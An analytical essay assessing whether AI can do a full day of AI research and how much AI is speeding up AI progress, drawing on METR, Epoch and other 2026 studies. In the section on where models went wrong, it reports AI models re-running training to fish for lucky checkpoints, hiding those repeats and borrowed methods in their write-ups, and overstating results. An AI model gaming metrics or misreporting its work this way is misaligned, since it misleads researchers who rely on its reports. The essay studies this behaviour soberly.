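Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and developers adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best when a computer can grade each attempt cheaply and within seconds. Tests can check code, and software can check a formal proof. This helps explain why AI has settled famous mathematical problems but still struggles to plan an experiment.

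No program can grade a choice of research direction in the same way. Suppose a researcher spends six weeks on a new method of filtering training data and sees no improvement. The idea may have been bad, the test model may have been too small to benefit from it, or there may have been a bug. The six weeks have produced one ambiguous grade, while a computer that checks one program a minute would have produced about 60,000 clear ones in that time.

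Developers could run many research projects at once, but this quickly becomes expensive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each agent $3,000 of credit for using an AI model during a six-day project. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would cost $30 million, not counting the chips needed to run the experiments.

Human graders are also inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review. A model trained on such decisions would therefore often be trained on outcomes that were due to chance.

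The pattern of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that AI had started to improve faster on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 also expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

One possible way round the problem is to train an AI reviewer and use its verdicts as grades. Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this, because their agents' AI reviewer rejected every draft of two papers that human experts also rejected. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of open scientific problems, also points out that a paper can read as sound even though its experiments were never run as described. A model trained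 on an AI reviewer's grades might therefore learn to write convincing papers without doing better research.

### Designing evaluations and doing a research group's everyday work

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement as well as long tasks with checkable results. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports, citing MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These arguments have no answer key, so the scorer has to judge whether the reasons support the conclusion, as a researcher does with a colleague's results.

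The models had improved, however. METR rated newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. It might, for example, be competent enough to discuss in a meeting but not worth the time to build.

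Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the output against a checklist of what Epoch would expect from an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. In October the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it.

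Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round, which included newer ones, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's ECI index. On a 20-item checklist, those scores would leave a person with seven things to fix in Astra's work and three or four in Fable's. Either model might still save time, but the person would have to find the faults before fixing them.

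### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Epoch's other test, InnovationEval, required a complete research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch asked two models to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to develop a technique that beat a strong existing baseline.

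OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement when the methods were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower. Epoch put Claude Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye say its technique failed to improve performance.

These results alone don't show whether the models lacked ideas or executed them poorly, so Epoch also tested models that already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate experiment Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. All three still scored below the original. Astra came closest, with a partial version of SDPO that it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly, which is a failure of judgement as much as of engineering.

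Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked original authors to review the results as they would for a conference. The authors phrased the questions without hinting at promising approaches. One question was how to control the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that no longer resemble the data it learned from.

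The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the paper on tables scored 1, a "strong reject".

The reviewers did praise some things, including the literature reviews. They were also interested in a minor result, that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely. The agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. This similarity suggests that agents can already make a reasonable first choice of what to try, which matters for the whole-day reading.

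### Where the models went wrong

The agents' main problem in the shadow evaluations was settling too early. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring 48 hours of exploration before any writing, unless a second AI judged that the agent had done enough. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Hong found a similar reliance on first attempts in Epoch's research tasks.

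Several models also reused existing ideas. Sol's small improvement in InnovationEval seems to have come from copying earlier methods, and Hong reports that models did the same in Epoch's own work. The shadow evaluations are less clear. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, thought it largely repeated earlier studies, but both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion. Most human research also builds on earlier work, but copying is a more serious fault in InnovationEval because the task was to invent something and the models' write-ups barely acknowledged what they had borrowed.

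InnovationEval produced the clearest cases of overstated results. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's write-up mentioned its repeats only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats at all.

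If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. A reader who sees only that run will think the method helps, so an honest researcher would report the average of all ten.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour and found no significant cheating. Their agents tended to drop attractive claims in favour of negative results. The tasks may explain the difference, because InnovationEval gave the models a number to improve and the shadow evaluations did not. However, the shadow agents drew broader conclusions than their evidence supported. The agent working on tables tried six signals of its own design, found that none worked, and claimed that no signal from inside the model would work. Nguyen called this "a huge leap".

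Models also had trouble picking out what mattered in their results. Hong found this across the research tasks in November. In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit too low for the models under test to finish their work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who saw that many blank answers would probably check the settings first.

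Criticism from other AI models didn't solve the problem. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including the objection that six hand-made signals can't rule out all others. But the AI reviewers listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the work. Both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to choose the best version would not have helped either.

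### What a person could do in a day

InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations reveal little about whether AI can do a competent person's day of work, because no competent person could pass either in a day. The two NeurIPS submissions came from months of work on their questions. A researcher would need to run 125 processors constantly to use 3,000 processor-hours within 24 hours, and would have no time to learn from one experiment before planning the next.

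The testers also compared the models with unusually successful research. Epoch chose SDPO because it worked. Other researchers have presumably tried to beat similar baselines and failed, but the comparison leaves out their attempts. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the whole-day reading.

How the models failed is more relevant. A researcher can't invent SDPO in a day, but can report honestly that the day's method made no difference, or recognise that a quick test on a small, hand-made dataset hasn't settled the question. Both are ordinary parts of a working day, and the models often got them wrong. An agent's first ten hours aren't directly comparable to a person's first day, because the agent may do several days' worth of coding in that time. But a researcher could see within a day that six failed signals leave many others untried.

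METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's everyday work come closer to what a person might do in a day. METR's philosophy task directly compares people with AI, and the people did better. METR's finding on evaluation design would be more informative if its staff had also scored colleagues' designs without knowing who wrote them, because researchers reject many of each other's ideas.

Epoch's standard is already a demanding human one, because it describes what Epoch expects of employees, who know the organisation's methods and house style. A skilled newcomer might miss some of the items too. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. If a contractor counts as a competent person, AI has passed that task, and the claim that no model met the standard slightly understates what AI can do.

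All of this evidence is thin. Kirgis and colleagues made only five runs, including two pilots, and InnovationEval covers a single human invention. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of that study's leaders write AI as Normal Technology, and they acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the research. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the reviews. They also reported that the agents fixed all but one of their errors, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix.

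### Newer models and rising scores

The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so neither Anthropic's model nor the original software alone explains them. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer OpenAI's best model either. The November tests are more useful for judging a forecast about late 2026 because they include Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

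Scores on Epoch's everyday work are rising, though unevenly. Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job and failed on every task. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 percentage points from one version of Fable to the next, while OpenAI's best score did not change.

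Another rise of 17 points would take Fable to 99%. It would be unwise to expect that by 31 December, because the models may have met the easier checklist items first. Hong and colleagues give the example of research planning, where models can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn them into experiments someone could run. A high average would also not be enough if the missing item made the conclusion wrong. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

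Another objection is that AI research may need less judgement than these tests require. Much of it consists of improving a number, such as the time needed to train a model. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents outdid human experts at training small language models efficiently, but they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is like this. AI as Normal Technology expects rapid progress where there is a clear signal to follow, but doubts that this kind of work alone could automate research more broadly.

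The whole-day reading may therefore already be close to true for a researcher who spends the whole day making one training run faster. Someone still has to notice when the faster run produces a model that is worse in a way the chosen metric doesn't capture, and most researchers also have to decide what to measure.

### Whether AI can do the whole day

The forecast is provisionally wrong on the whole-day reading, by a wider margin than on the delegated-work reading. In the earlier example of a researcher testing a data filter, an agent could probably suggest the idea, write the filter and keep the training runs going. It would be much less reliable at noticing that leaked test questions had caused the improvement, or at deciding whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was bad or the experiment was too small. The models failed at these points in the shadow evaluations and in Epoch's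 tests.

The best evidence against this verdict would be a model that did as well as colleagues in a blind comparison of their work. Such a model would satisfy the whole-day reading even if it could not invent another SDPO. An AI company might already have an unreleased model that good. But Fable 5.2, the strongest model in Epoch's November test, could not complete any of Epoch's tasks to the standard of the people who normally do them.

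## Checking the predicted consequence: faster AI progress

Dalrymple also predicted that AI progress would speed up further, because AI would be able to improve itself by working on the maths and computer science parts of its own development. For that to be right, AI must produce new results in those fields, the results must help people build AI, and progress must get faster because of them. AI produced many new results in autumn 2026. The evidence that its work speeds up AI development is patchier, and the best evidence of faster progress comes from one company, which kept most of it secret.

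### New algorithms in autumn 2026

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies, and engineers use it in phone calls, medical scans and much else. Since the 1960s, the standard method has taken about n log n steps for a signal of n samples. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, OpenAI proved on 24 November that the transform can be done in about n√(log n) steps, and no fewer, in a standard model of computation. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the number of steps could fall by a factor of four or five. That estimate ignores fixed overheads, which can be large for a newly discovered algorithm.

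The same day, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as which factory should supply which shop. The new algorithm is efficient, and the number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

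A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. The paper gives a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

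AI can therefore do original computer science at the highest level. But people had stated all three problems precisely long beforehand, and a proof can be checked. Much of a working day in AI research involves neither a precisely stated problem nor a result that can be checked the way a proof can.

### Gains in training code and chips

None of these three algorithms has a documented use in training or running an AI model, but they are only weeks old. They may never matter much for that work, because most of a language model's computing goes to multiplying large grids of numbers, which is a different problem from the ones they solve.

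The best-documented gains came earlier, from more modest work. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the multiplications in a kernel, a small program that tells a chip how to do one kind of calculation. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power. Since AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, AI was already speeding up its own training at least six months before Dalrymple's interview.

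A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of it, so no improvement to that kernel could save more than that.

This is a reason to be careful with a figure from Anthropic. The company asks each new model to speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. If such code took up 5% of a real training run, tripling its speed would make the whole run 3.4% faster, and the 52-fold improvement would make it 5.2% faster. The gain may be even smaller, because engineers have usually optimised production code already.

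AI's larger contribution is probably the ordinary code it writes for researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July note, METR (2026) used the figure to estimate that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. One version of the calculation gave a multiplier of 2.3 to 2.7.

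METR also listed reasons why that figure could be too high. AI may simply write longer programs, or researchers may enjoy producing code that contributes nothing. Agents may also speed people up more than 20-fold on programs that nobody would otherwise have written and that are worth only 5–20% as much as normal code.

AI has done less to invent new training methods. In Epoch AI's test, models that had to invent one achieved only a small part of the improvement that human researchers had made. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, after seeing Anthropic's internal data, concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers did describe "signs of life". Dalrymple may therefore have been right in January that self-improvement was "now beginning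 for algorithms too", but people were still leading that work in October.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough check of whether progress has sped up. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including the scores of unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves.

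Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Some news coverage left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

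The public part of METR's evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers uncertainty from errors in each model's score, but not from the choice of which models to include, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Changing METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

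The acceleration is hard to see without the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. That is plausible, since a lasting change of pace should show up in successive models, but outsiders can't test the unreleased ones.

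When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were understated, the factor of 1.9 would be too high.

Task horizons show even less sign of acceleration. The 3.6-month doubling time that The Information reported in November equals the 109 days from METR's old tasks for models released since 2024, so the acceleration factor is 1. Compared with the 89 days from the revised tasks, the November figure would be a slight slowdown. The November calculation may cover some of the same months as the January one, which would hide a recent change, and it may leave out Anthropic's strongest internal models. Still, the public horizons alone suggest that AI progressed at the same rate in 2026 as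 in 2025. The earlier acceleration that Epoch AI found seemed to come from reasoning models, which people had designed to work through a problem before answering.

Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

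METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These circumstances make the estimate less independent than an outside audit with full rights to publish, though none of them is scandalous.

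### What Anthropic had said in August

Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure. It wrote in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was not very sure of this, and Benzinga (2026) reported that it had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and so no longer registered improvements in its models.

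The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

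The exact number matters because Anthropic says it will meet one of its safety thresholds when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by early November Anthropic was telling investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who read only the public version of METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

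Anthropic's August statement and METR's November estimate can both be right, because they measure different things. METR's figure of 1.9 compares the current pace with the pace before October 2025, whatever caused the change. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. If AI causes only part of the increase, Anthropic's figure should be lower.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

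METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute had not caused the company's speed-up. But it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause.

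*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, estimates from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72. The round figure of two gives 1.8. The estimate therefore contains no new measurement, and if METR's guess of 80% is wrong, so is the 1.7.

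To make AI progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to speed up researchers by far more than that. Cotra explains that a model's capabilities depend on how much computing goes into its training and on how good the algorithms are. If AI improves only the algorithms, they have to improve two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms also require experiments, so faster researchers soon have to wait for chips. If labour and experiments matter about equally, researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone moves faster, so Cotra guesses that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast.

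In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems wise because staff voted with emoji reactions.

Karthik Tadepalli, who first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind, raises an economic objection. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so, less of the acceleration has to be due to AI.

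He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress in algorithms is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how much faster researchers work and C is the computing power available for experiments, both compared with trend. If C doubles and L stays at 1, algorithms improve 1.37 times as fast, because 2^0.45 is 1.37. Tadepalli gives the effect on overall progress as a factor of 1.24. That fits an assumption that algorithms drive about two-thirds of progress in ordinary times, with training computing driving the rest.

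The same formula can show how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. The table leaves out Cotra's point about easy discoveries running out, and including it would raise every figure.

| Computing for experiments | Speed-up needed if algorithms drive two-thirds of progress | Speed-up needed if they drive nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 5.3 times | 3.9 times |
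| Twice the trend | 3.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Three times the trend | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

The right-hand column matters because Anthropic's chief science officer has since written, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan does not give a share of nine-tenths, but if algorithms dominate, researchers need less help from AI to double the overall pace. He also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Tadepalli's emphasis on experiments.

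Kaplan published Anthropic's record on another measure of progress, pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text before its final stages of training). The record can't settle the dispute over acceleration because it leaves out any later gains from reinforcement learning.

Tadepalli also doubts that researchers work anywhere near ten times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up implies that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. He suspects that the researchers themselves would disagree. In its survey, OpenAI asked its staff about a similar trade-off. The median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing, which imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. In Greenblatt's model, that would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

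However, the 1.3 figure is probably too low. OpenAI asked what people would give up to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly larger than 10–12%.

In a follow-up on 28 November, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) put AI's share of the acceleration below 50% once computing for experiments is included. The argument's weakness is that he infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for it. Chips are scarce, so a company can't always buy as many as it wants. Also, if Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

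Anthropic could largely resolve this by publishing how much computing it devotes to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing. But during METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

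It seems safe to say that AI causes some of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR saw evidence that isn't public, and Tadepalli's objection reduces AI's share of the acceleration but does not eliminate it. The 80% figure is much less certain, and a share of about half would fit the public evidence just as well.

### Forecasts for 2027 and the case against an explosion

METR's estimate surprised professional AI forecasters. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Less than three months before the update, the chance that the factor would be at least 1.7 by November was below 4% even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model.

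Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep, even if those humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its sense of which experiments are worth running, in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its work AI performs gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The project's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, but the date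 moves later if they also assume a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

These methods could all be wrong together, because some start from METR's estimate and others from Anthropic's figures. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. Tadepalli makes the more basic objection that evidence of AI automating AI research does not show that AI will soon outdo experts in fields where useful data are slow to collect.

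In September, Naam (2026) had made a broader case against runaway progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If a 10% improvement in AI led to a further 2%, which led to another 0.4%, and so on, the total would approach only 12.5%, so the feedback would speed up progress without causing an explosion.

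METR's assessment, published five weeks later, weakens one part of Naam's case, his claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But one company doubling its pace is still far from runaway acceleration, and Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that the field needed better data.

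Another argument against an explosion is that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. If AI can't discover or test such algorithms without ever more chips, faster thinking will not be enough to cause an explosion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this slows the feedback but argues that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their algorithmic progress.

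Dalrymple's forecast doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. He predicted a further acceleration, and in January he wrote that he did not expect self-improvement to run away within days or weeks. If AI speeds up its own development without an intelligence explosion, as Naam describes, Dalrymple's prediction would still be correct.

### Faster progress without a full day's work

AI could have doubled the pace of progress without automating a full day of research. Suppose a researcher's eight-hour day consists of ten half-hour coding jobs and three hours of reading results, planning and talking to colleagues. If an agent cuts each coding job to three minutes, the day's work takes three and a half hours and the researcher is 2.3 times as fast, even though the agent has done no task that takes a person longer than half an hour.

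METR (2026) had made a similar point in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the report's argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. OpenAI's agents could be speeding up the company's research in this way, even though they completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour assignments unaided in October.

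The order of events also counts against using the acceleration as proof. METR dates the faster period from October 2025, three months before the Guardian interview. The best 50% horizon METR had measured by that October was well under five hours, so agents that did a full day's work can't have started Anthropic's acceleration. AI's share of the acceleration has probably grown since then, which fits Dalrymple's mechanism, but he expected a day of automated work to come before faster progress.

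A speed-up as large as Cotra's, however, would require AI to do, or make unnecessary, at least nine-tenths of the work, because a researcher who gets through ten days' work in one can spend at most a tenth of the original time on it. AI could hardly do that without taking over many of the longer jobs and some of the judgement. The failures in Epoch AI's everyday tasks and in the shadow evaluations are hard to reconcile with AI doing that much, which is another reason to think the true speed-up is smaller.

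The most relevant evidence on whether AI can automate a full day of work comes from an Anthropic researcher, who told METR that colleagues once left some ideas untested, since implementing each one meant one or two days of work. With AI assistance, they now try far more of them. If the agents write most of that code, they are already doing jobs that used to fill a person's day. A researcher still has to choose the ideas and may have to step in several times before the code works.
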